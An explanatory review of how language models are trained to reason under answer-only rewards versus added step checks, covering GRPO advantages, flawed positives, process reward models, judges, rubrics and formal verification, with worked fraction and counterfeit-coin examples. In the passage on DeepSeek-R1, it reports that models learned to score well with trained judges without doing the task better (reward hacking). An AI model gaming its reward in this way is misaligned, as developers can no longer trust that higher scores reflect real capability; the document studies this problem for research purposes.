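# Training language models to reason by requiring both a correct answer and valid steps

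## Correct answers, invalid steps and the case for checking both

Language models solve mathematical and logical problems more reliably when they write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Developers now train models to reason this way mostly by checking their answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An attempt can reach the correct answer even though its reasoning contains an error, so some researchers also check the reasoning. Some of their training schemes give full credit only when both the answer and the steps are correct, while others apply the extra check less strictly.

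Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, by an invalid step. The upper 6 stands for six ones and the lower 6 for six tens, and neither is a factor of the number it appears in. The same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, when the true value is 13/32. Apart from trivial cases such as 10/20, it works for only three other two-digit fractions below 1 (19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story about the lecturer Haim Shapira, who "simplified" 16/64 this way in front of a class of engineering students. Nobody objected for more than a minute and a half. A teacher or training program that checks only the final answer would have to give this solution full marks.

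### How answer-only training works

Researchers call the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer a trace, and they divide it into steps, often one per line. An answer check tests whether the final answer matches the known correct one. A step check tests whether the steps are valid, and a trained model, a prompted judge or a formal prover can carry it out. A trace with a correct answer and at least one invalid step is a flawed positive, also called a "false positive" or "lucky guess" in some papers. In answer-only training, the answer check alone determines what the model learns from.

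Answer checks are popular because they take few resources and don't require a human to read anything. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, describes how they work in mathematics. A program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard format and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer.

The simplest way to learn from an answer check is rejection sampling. The model produces many traces per problem, the check removes those with wrong answers, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this filter with a correct answer as the only criterion. A trace that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes therefore enters the training set, just like one that divides top and bottom by 16.

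Reinforcement learning also uses the failed traces. Each trace receives a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce traces with high reward and less likely to produce traces with low reward. When a program computes the reward by checking answers or running tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach popular. DeepSeek's researchers rewarded correct final answers and adherence to an output format, and deliberately did not constrain the reasoning that led to the answer. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

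Most such training now runs on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the method. For each problem the model samples a group of $G$ traces (64 in that paper, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and trace $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes the trace's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes a trace more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the reward depends only on the answer, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the trace gets the same advantage, so an update that makes the valid steps more likely also does so for any invalid step among them.

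In a group of eight traces for one problem, two might reach the correct answer by sound reasoning, two might reach it despite an invalid step, and four might end in a wrong answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Traces | Answer | Steps | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | all valid | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | correct | at least one invalid | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | wrong | at least one invalid | 0 | −1 |

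The mean reward is 4/8, or 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ for the standard deviation gives ±0.94, which makes no real difference.) The flawed positives get the same advantage as the sound solutions, and half of the total positive advantage in this group goes to traces that contain an error.

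Other mixtures can be worse. Suppose the problem is hard, seven traces fail and the eighth reaches the correct answer by luck. The mean reward is 1/8, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the lucky trace has an advantage of about +2.65. The advantage is this large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that advantages grow on problems where nearly all traces succeed or nearly all fail. If all eight traces reach the correct answer, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from them, however many contain errors.

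Answer-only training also makes every step in a wrong-answer trace less likely, including the correct ones. In an analysis of 1,000 solutions from the model Qwen3-8B, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that about half of the steps in wrong-answer traces were correct.

### What the reward measures

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put the difficulty into one formula. Let $a$ be the probability that the model's reasoning is valid, and $e$ the probability that invalid reasoning lands on the correct answer anyway. A correct answer can then come about in two ways. The model may reason validly, with probability $a$, in which case Ye and colleagues assume that it practically always gets the answer. Or it may reason invalidly, with probability $1-a$, and reach the answer with probability $e$. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the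 expected reward is the sum of the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \approx a + e(1-a) = (1-e)\,a + e$$

The $e$ at the end is the reward a model would get with no valid reasoning. The factor $1-e$ is the rate at which the reward rises as reasoning becomes valid more often. If the answer is a long number that a model is very unlikely to guess, $e$ is close to 0 and the reward nearly equals $a$. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gives $e = 1/4$.

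The paper's own example falls somewhere between these cases. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The trace starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, and draws its conclusions from which side is heavier, even though the two sides wouldn't balance if every coin were genuine. It still ends with the correct answer of 2 weighings, which is easy to guess because it is a small whole number.

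In the group of eight, two traces reason validly, so $a = 1/4$. Of the other six, two have the correct answer, so $e = 1/3$. The formula gives 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2, which is the mean reward computed above. Now suppose training raises the mean reward to 3/4. Valid reasoning could have become more common, with $a$ rising from 1/4 to 5/8 and $e$ unchanged. But an answer check cannot distinguish this from the model getting better at reaching correct answers through invalid steps, with $e$ doubling to 2/3 and $a$ still at 1/4.

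The assumption that valid reasoning nearly always leads to an answer marked correct is reasonable but not exact. A correct answer in an unexpected format can fail the answer check, and the reference answer is sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite rule-based checks for mathematics that accept, on average, only 86% to 93% of correct answers.

Ye and colleagues conclude that lucky successes bias training towards flawed reasoning, but the formula alone does not establish this. If $e$ were a constant below 1, the expected reward would still rise with $a$ and peak at $a = 1$, so a model that maximized it would reason validly. The conclusion holds only if $e$ depends on what the model learns. That is plausible, since some shortcuts succeed far more often than others and training strengthens the ones that succeed, but it requires separate evidence.

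Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, drop the assumption that valid reasoning always succeeds. They write $\alpha$ for its success rate and $\beta$ for the success rate of invalid reasoning (the $e$ above), so the expected reward becomes $a\alpha + (1-a)\beta$. Their theorem is reassuring. In large groups, as long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, answer-only GRPO gives valid traces a positive advantage on average and invalid traces a negative one. In the group of eight, likewise, the two valid traces average +1, while the six invalid ones average −1/3, because four of them get −1 and two get +1. Answer-only training therefore discourages invalid reasoning as a whole, but it still encourages the invalid traces that reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can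 fail when a bias left over from pre-training happens to produce right answers on some kind of problem, in which case training reinforces the bias.

### Four premises

The case for adding a step check rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Answer-only training rewards many flawed positives.
2. Rewarding them does harm.
3. A step check can find them well enough.
4. Acting on the step check improves traces without costing accuracy.

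The share of correct responses with flawed reasoning traces depends on the model, the problems and the judge. Ye and colleagues, using Claude as the judge, put it at 26.28% for one small mathematics model before reinforcement learning.

It is harder to establish that invalid steps do harm. In a proof or a worked solution for a student, the reasoning is the product, so an invalid step is a defect even if the answer is correct. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report on DeepSeek's proof-writing model, that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs. Whether flawed positives also damage later accuracy is a separate question. A habit of cancelling digits should give a wrong answer on the next fraction, and answer-only training would then penalize it, which is roughly why Wen and colleagues are optimistic. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues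 (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks with answer-only rewards. After training, the traces on 17 of those tasks were less useful to a second model that had to work out the answer without seeing the question. This test measures how complete and clear a trace is, and only indirectly whether its steps are valid.

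DeepSeek has acted on both sides of the third premise. For *DeepSeek-R1*, its researchers chose not to use trained models to judge either answers or steps in reasoning tasks, because in large-scale reinforcement learning they had seen models learn to score well with such judges without doing the task better (reward hacking). Later in 2025, Shao and colleagues at the company trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward. They had little choice, since a proof has no final answer to compare with a reference.

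The last premise could fail if the stricter rule leaves too few successes to learn from. Counting the two flawed positives in the group of eight as failures reduces the successes from four to two. On a harder problem there may be none left, and GRPO then provides no training signal from that problem. If the step check also rejects some sound traces, the model loses good examples too. Training could therefore improve the traces but lead to fewer correct answers.

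### The first comparison

Before GRPO existed, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared answer and step feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured both the error rate on final answers and the "trace error", the share of correct-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one incorrect step. One such solution was for a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model had to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

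Two of their models make the cleanest comparison. One was trained by repeated rejection sampling on final answers, starting from a prompt with five worked examples, and the other by imitating human-written solutions. With majority voting over 96 attempts, their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. Answer feedback gave nearly the same accuracy as imitation and used much cheaper labels, but it produced worse reasoning.

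The paper is better known for a larger fall in trace error, from 14.0% to 3.4%. This fall compares two different systems, so it doesn't measure the effect of replacing answer feedback with step feedback. The 14.0% is from Google's earlier PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% is from a DeepMind model that first learned from human-written solutions. It then went through several rounds in which it produced 96 solutions per problem and trained on the one that a reward model (a second model, trained to score solutions) rated highest. At test time, the reward model again helped choose among 96 attempts. Much of the gain came from this test-time selection, which cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% when applied to the model that had only imitated human solutions, without any reinforcement learning.

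More surprisingly, the reward model behind the 3.4% trace error was trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained it only to predict whether a solution's final answer would be correct, yet its scores agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. They guess that recognizing a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to this kind of mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. A reward model trained on human step labels did about as well in the same two roles, with a trace error of 3.8% compared with 3.4% and a final-answer error of 12.9% compared with 12.7%.

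The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% means little. Each figure comes from 200 solutions and is an average over raters who often disagreed. For the model with 3.4%, the rate is 6.8% if we count every solution that either rater marked as flawed, and 0.0% if we count only those that both did.

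## What counts as a valid step and how it is checked

The human raters in DeepMind's 2022 study often disagreed about whether a solution contained an incorrect step. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people can object to a step for different reasons. Under the logical standard, which matters most here, a step is valid if it follows from the problem statement, the earlier steps and accepted background facts. A trace is valid if all its steps are valid and together establish the answer.

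A trace with a correct answer is therefore a flawed positive if it contains one invalid step, however small. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule but does not specify what counts as "logically invalid", and deciding that is most of the difficulty.

### Valid, true, useful and harmless

A step can be invalid even when its conclusion is true. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the premises "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", where the task is to decide whether C follows. A trace first derives B from "if A then B" and A, which is valid. It then derives C from B and "if A then B". C is true, but it doesn't follow from those two statements. A grader who checked only whether each line was true would accept this step.

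A valid step can also be useless. While reducing 16/64, a model could state that 64 is a power of 2 and that 16 is a perfect square, and be no closer to an answer. A check for validity alone would pass both statements. A wrong step doesn't always change the final answer. If a model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 and the question asks for the absolute value of x, the answer is still correct.

A step can also follow validly from an earlier mistake. Kamoi and colleagues check each step on its own, so such a step passes. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, instead label every step after the first failure as incorrect. This choice doesn't affect a rule that fails a trace for a single error, but it changes any average over steps.

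A valid trace need not show how the model reached its answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had a small model answer mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. A model like this could recall an answer and then write a derivation to fit it. A sound derivation should pass a step check, because the check applies only to the text.

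### Hard cases

Mang and colleagues also sorted flawed positives into six types. They collected four responses to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks, using a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on answers alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, and four PhD students classified the responses by hand. A response can contain several types of error.

| Type | Example | Count |
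|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
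| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

A strict checker should fail solutions that reach the correct answer by numerical coincidence. Ding and colleagues describe an example. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of A's elements. Each element $a$ contributes $2^{a-1}$ sets, so A must be {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, with sum 55. The model miscounted the sets and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which also add up to 55, even though they didn't satisfy its own equation.

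Miracle steps should also fail, since nothing in the trace supports the value that appears. Inductive overgeneralization should fail too, unless the cases tested are the only possible ones. Guessing a rule from three cases doesn't establish it, though it may be a sensible use of time in a competition that asks only for a number.

Whether an unverified assumption is acceptable depends on the problem. If the problem asks for the largest triangle, a model that assumes it is equilateral has skipped the main part of the argument and should fail. But if the problem states that some quantity is the same for every triangle, the model can legitimately calculate it for an equilateral one.

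Neglected preconditions, the most common type, are harder to judge. Dividing $x^2 = 2x$ by $x$ gives $x = 2$ and loses the solution $x = 0$. If the problem says that $x$ is positive, the division is valid and the model has only left out an obvious remark. If the problem doesn't say so, the step is invalid, even when the lost solution turns out not to matter. A careless checker will confuse the two cases and fail traces for omitting an obvious remark.

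Some errors don't affect the final answer, which raises the question of whether strict checking is worthwhile. In one problem from the paper, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model must find where it started. A model trained only on answers treated each of the three operations as a full round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. It still got the correct answer, (−7, −1), because any two rounds return a point to its starting position. Another model, which Mang and colleagues had trained with a step check, proved that two rounds cancel out and deduced the answer correctly, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking its result. By the definition above, both traces are flawed positives. Failing the second trace is consistent with that definition, but it treats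 a slip in an optional check like a misunderstanding of the problem.

Together, neglected preconditions and outcome irrelevance make up 49 of the 131 errors in the table. Reasonable graders could disagree about many of these, so two studies may report different shares of flawed positives only because they used different standards.

Models that reason at length often make a mistake and then correct it. Mang and colleagues tell their judge not to count such mistakes. Ding and colleagues make no exception for them in their definition, and they suggest that an answer that depends heavily on long self-correction could itself be a kind of flawed positive. A reasonable compromise is to ignore a step that the model explicitly withdraws, if nothing later relies on it.

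This requires the checker to recognize a failed correction. In another example from Ding and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to find a number k. A slip led it to the equation $k^3 - 6k^2 + 24k - 35 = 0$, which should have had $12k$ instead of $24k$. It tried k = 5, got 60 instead of 0, wrote that something was wrong and that the roots needed another look, and then gave 5 as its final answer. The answer is correct, since 5 solves the equation without the slip, but the trace contains only evidence against it.

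### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a trace, usually between 0 and 1. Training one requires many labeled steps. People can write the labels, but this is expensive, and annotators can disagree. Kamoi and colleagues note that 30% of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench, a common test of error-finding in mathematics, were discarded because the annotators disagreed too much.

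A popular alternative estimates the labels by sampling. To label step $r$, a language model receives the problem and the trace up to that step, and continues from there $n$ times. The label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer:

$$q_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer from continuation $i$, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, the label is 0.75. Developers can use this number directly or round it to "correct" or "incorrect".

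The method needs no human judgment, but it predicts whether a solution will succeed, not whether a step is valid. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls such scores prospective and a check of the step itself retrospective. The difference matters most for flawed positives. Suppose a trace cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Nearly every continuation will report 1/4, which is correct, so the invalid step gets a label close to 1. But a valid first step on a very hard problem can also get a label near 0, if the model seldom reaches the correct answer from there. PRMs trained on these labels are good at finding mistakes that lead to a wrong answer, which an answer check would catch anyway.

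### Judges that look for the first error

A judge is a language model that reads the whole trace, often together with the correct answer, and writes a critique before giving a verdict. It can detect errors that span several steps, such as an omitted case or an unsupported assumption. A judge may be a general-purpose model given suitable instructions or a model with extra training for judging.

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to find the first error in traces with correct answers. During training it received +1 for a correct verdict on whether the trace was flawed and −1 for an incorrect one. When it correctly called a trace flawed, it also lost $|\hat{t} - t^*|/n$, where $\hat{t}$ is the step it named, $t^*$ is the step with the first error and $n$ is the number of steps. If the error is in step 4 of 10 and the judge names step 7, the reward is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Without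 this deduction, the judge could score well by guessing "flawed" or "sound" without locating any error. The labels came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept a trace only if three attempts by that model put the error at the same step. A wrong label therefore stays in the data only if Qwen3-32B makes the same mistake all three times.

What a judge misses also depends on its instructions. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judges to presume that the reasoning is correct unless they find a logical, computational or factual error, or a contradiction. A solution that shows no steps counts as correct by default. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 therefore passes if it gives only the answer, but fails if it shows that it cancelled the sixes.

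### Problem-specific rubrics

Unlike general instructions, a rubric can specify which conditions matter in a particular problem. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem, with points for steps such as checking the domain of a function or linking one result to the next. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score traces with these rubrics.

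Mang and colleagues compared three ways of detecting flawed positives by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a checker finds most flawed traces and raises few false alarms. The rubric model scored 0.693, a prompted 4-billion-parameter judge 0.549, and a process reward model about 0.38. However, Gemini both wrote the rubrics and scored the rubric model's training examples, so they acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a strong teacher.

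Rubrics are also incomplete. An error goes undetected if the scheme doesn't deduct points for it. A valid but unusual method can lose points if the scheme doesn't fit it, although Gemini is instructed to write schemes that suit any method. Of the traces that the rubric model gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% were flawed.

### Formal checking

Formal tools can verify a step exactly, once someone has translated it into a formal language. For problems in pure logic, the translation is easy. Kamoi and colleagues use Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. They give it the premises of a step and the negation of its conclusion, and if these can't all be true together, the step is valid. In the example with A, B and C, the faulty second step derives C from B and "if A then B". Both premises can be true while C is false, so Z3 rejects the step even though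 C is true. Their method, FoVer, uses Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label 40,000 steps, which are used to train PRMs that score reasoning in ordinary language.

The weak point in checking ordinary mathematics is the translation into a formal language. In *Safe*, a language model translates each step into a statement in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and a second model tries to prove it. Each step has one of four outcomes: it needs no check, its translation fails, its proof succeeds or its proof fails. One step in the paper concludes that a shirt on sale for $14.40 at 60% off originally cost $36. The translation sets the sale price at 0.4 times the original price, and Lean confirms the conclusion. If the translator had written 0.6 by mistake, Lean would have confirmed an original price of $24 instead.

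Liu and colleagues turned 30,809 of 43,652 steps (71%) into legal Lean statements, and the prover succeeded on 81.2% of those. A language model rated 18.6% of the statements a poor match for the original step. A successful proof is good evidence that a step is valid if the translation is faithful, but a failed proof is much weaker evidence of an error, because the translation may be wrong or the prover too weak.

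LeanPRM partly avoids the problem by having one model write each step in words and in Lean together. Lean then checks the formal version, and another model separates mathematical errors from merely formal ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. They then removed the proofs whose first failure was formal, but in the two largest remaining classes of error, Claude Opus 5 had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

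### From step scores to one verdict

A judge usually gives one verdict on the whole trace, but a PRM scores each step, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a trace has four steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, and the passing mark is 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.40 | fail |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.32 | fail |
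| Mean | 3.2 / 4 | 0.80 | pass |
| All-steps threshold | every score at least 0.5? | no | fail |

The trace passes under the mean because three good steps outweigh a doubtful one. Averaging therefore fits poorly with the definition of validity, under which one bad step is enough to fail a trace. Padding makes the problem worse, because adding six trivial steps with scores of 0.95 would raise the mean to 0.89 without fixing the doubtful step.

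The minimum and the all-steps threshold give the same pass-or-fail result if they use the same passing mark, since the lowest score reaches the mark exactly when all the scores do. The minimum can also be used to rank traces, and Kamoi and colleagues use it to choose among several solutions to a problem.

The product of the step scores shrinks as a trace gets longer. Ten steps with scores of 0.9 pass under the other three rules, but their product is only 0.35. If each score is an accurate probability that the step is valid given that the earlier ones are, then 0.35 is the probability that the whole trace is valid, and the trace probably contains an error. But PRM scores are rarely that accurate. If the PRM gives 0.9 to steps that are almost always valid, the product penalizes traces for being long.

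None of these rules deals well with self-correction. A mistake that the model later corrects still has a low score, so the minimum stays low however good the rest of the trace is, unless the PRM was trained to handle such passages. *Safe* instead uses a very small neural network to turn the sequence of formal outcomes into a score. The network is trained to predict whether the final answer was correct, so it has the same weakness as labels from sampled continuations.

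### How accurate the checks are

A step check can make two kinds of error. A false accept passes a flawed trace, and a false reject fails a sound one.

Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench from the correct-answer solutions in ProcessBench. They report recall, the share of flawed traces that a checker flags, and precision, the share of flagged traces that are flawed. Many models had high recall but low precision. Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 97.9% of the flawed traces, but only 69.4% of its flags were correct. A 72-billion-parameter PRM had a recall of 91.0% and a precision of 74.3%. The researchers found that such models often objected to trivial matters like unsimplified fractions. Their own trained judge had a higher precision than either model, at 87.5%, with a recall of 91.4%.

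Precision also depends on how many of the traces are flawed. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human annotators on 859 solutions. Gemini passed 9 of 304 flawed solutions and rejected 93 of 555 sound ones. That means 93 of its 388 rejections were wrong, although Mang and colleagues write that it "makes very few spurious accusations". The 98.1% precision they report is the share of solutions passed by Gemini that were sound. On olympiad problems, where more than half of the solutions were flawed, 18 of 136 rejections were wrong, compared with 50 of 94 on the easier MATH problems, where most solutions were sound. Gemini rejected about the same share of sound solutions on both, at 16% and 18%.

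PRIME, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, covers university-level mathematics, science and engineering. Experts gave each of its 2,530 solutions two labels, one for whether the answer is correct and one for whether both the answer and the reasoning are correct. To make the test difficult, the researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B on each candidate solution eight times and kept only the solutions on which its verdicts varied. The accuracies below are in percent.

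| Checker | Answer | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 91.5 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.8 | 77.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5, chat version | 85.4 | 72.4 |

Models that reason before giving a verdict lose only a few points when they have to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. CompassVerifier, a model built for comparing answers, loses 15. Its score of 73.3% still overstates how well it judges reasoning. The published percentages imply that flawed positives make up only about 17% of the benchmark, so a checker can ignore the reasoning and still be right most of the time. CompassVerifier caught only 4.7% of the flawed positives. Wang and colleagues report this figure for eight checkers, which don't include the strongest models in the table. The best of the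 eight, GPT-OSS-120B, caught 45.9%, although the selection method may have put it at a disadvantage.

The results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict, since the typical error is a false reject in FlawedPositiveBench and a false accept in PRIME. Qwen3-4B caught 84.3% of flawed positives in FlawedPositiveBench (in thinking mode) and 22.1% in PRIME. PRIME has harder material, and its selection method favours subtle errors. The instructions also differ. Ding and colleagues ask the judge to criticize a solution paragraph by paragraph, while Wang and colleagues ask it to presume that the reasoning is correct. A checker's measured accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with other instructions or other problems.

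Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). On ProcessBench, these models scored between 79.8 and 84.9, about the same as a 4-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels, which scored 83.0. The newer models did much better on the harder proofs in IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded proofs for olympiad-level problems. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect proofs) was 80.7% to 85.4%, compared with 57.0% for the small model and 50% for guessing.

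On the 200 proofs of LeanPRM's own benchmark, the four models labelled every step correctly in only 71.7% to 80.3% of cases. Some of these failures have more to do with what counts as an error than with the mathematics. LeanPRM can count a true but poorly justified step as an error, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. In one proof that all four models mislabelled, the last of 19 steps only introduces the letter S for a sum. LeanPRM labels this step incorrect because the proof stops there, before reaching its conclusion.

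## What answer-only training does to reasoning

Errors in step checks also make it harder to measure how often answer-only training rewards correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Researchers need a judge of the steps to count these cases, and a judge that often rejects sound reasoning will overcount them.

### How common flawed positives are

Ding and colleagues gave three models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, problems with whole-number answers from the DAPO-Math collection. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, they found flaws in 20% to 40% of the traces with correct answers, depending on the model. This is consistent with the 26.28% that Ye and colleagues reported for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using Claude as the judge.

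Two other figures look lower, but they are shares of all responses, including those with wrong answers. Human experts working with Wang and colleagues found that 16.98% of responses to university-level science and engineering problems were flawed positives. *ContextRL* (2026), which describes a method for training models that take images as well as text, reports 20,600 flawed positives among about 230,000 responses, or 8.9%.

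| Model | Judge | Reported share | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 1.7 to 70 billion parameters | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% of correct answers | 20–40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Claude | 26.28% of correct answers | 26.28% |
| Various open and commercial models | Human experts | 16.98% of responses | 28%, if 60% of answers were correct |
| A multimodal model during training | A reward model with extra context | 8.9% of responses | about 15% |

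The 15% rests on the assumption that every response the reward model accepted had a correct answer. The 60% is only an illustration. The experts' figure may also come from an unusual sample, because it matches the share of flawed positives in the finished PRIME benchmark, for which Wang and colleagues kept only responses that were hard to judge.

Judging errors can change these figures a great deal. If $p$ is the true share of flawed traces among correct answers, a judge with false-accept rate $f_a$ and false-reject rate $f_r$ will report

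$$m = (1-f_a)\,p + f_r\,(1-p)$$

When Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human annotators, it passed 3% of the flawed solutions and rejected 17% of the sound ones. At those error rates, a true share of 10% flawed solutions would appear as 25%, and a model with no flawed solutions would appear to have 17%. If Claude and Qwen3-32B made errors at the same rates, the true share behind the 26.28% would be about 12%, and the range of 20% to 40% would become about 4% to 29%. Their actual error rates on these traces are unknown, so these estimates are a reason to treat the reported figures with caution but can't be used to correct them.

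A program can check reasoning steps if the mathematics is simple enough. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school word problems and records which quantities each step should use, so that every line can be checked. They trained a very small model (124 million parameters) from scratch to imitate valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones.

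| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | With an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

This model never received a reward for an answer, and its training data contained no invalid traces. Flawed positives can therefore arise without answer-only training. They can appear whenever a model is given problems harder than those it was trained on, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

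However, the program can reject valid steps. For example, if a problem states that each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees, a step that uses the number of manatees in place of the number of glands fails the check, even though the two numbers are equal. Of the 750 invalid traces for the longest problems, 377 used the wrong inputs in some step, and an unknown number of these may only have made valid substitutions like this one. Another 352 didn't follow the required format well enough for the program to read them.

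Larger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning on hard problems. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their own 4-billion-parameter model had sometimes answered correctly, but never with sound reasoning. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The questions were chosen because they tend to produce flawed solutions, and newer models have since overtaken all four, so the figures show only that the problem isn't confined to small models.

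### How the share changes during training

When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer-only rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but around 30% of its correct answers continued to have flawed reasoning traces.

Wen and colleagues found that answer-only training improved reasoning somewhat. They trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B on problems from the same collection with DAPO, an open-source answer-only recipe, and had an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judge the traces. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training and kept rising slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but many of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, accuracy also improved faster than the reasoning behind correct answers.

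The two experiments differ in both model and judge, so it isn't clear why the share of correct answers with valid reasoning stayed flat in one and improved in the other. Even when that share is flat, the model can reason validly more often if its accuracy rises. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of correct answers still have flawed reasoning. Out of 100 traces, the number with a correct answer and valid reasoning triples from 14 to 42, and the number with a correct answer and flawed reasoning triples from 6 to 18.

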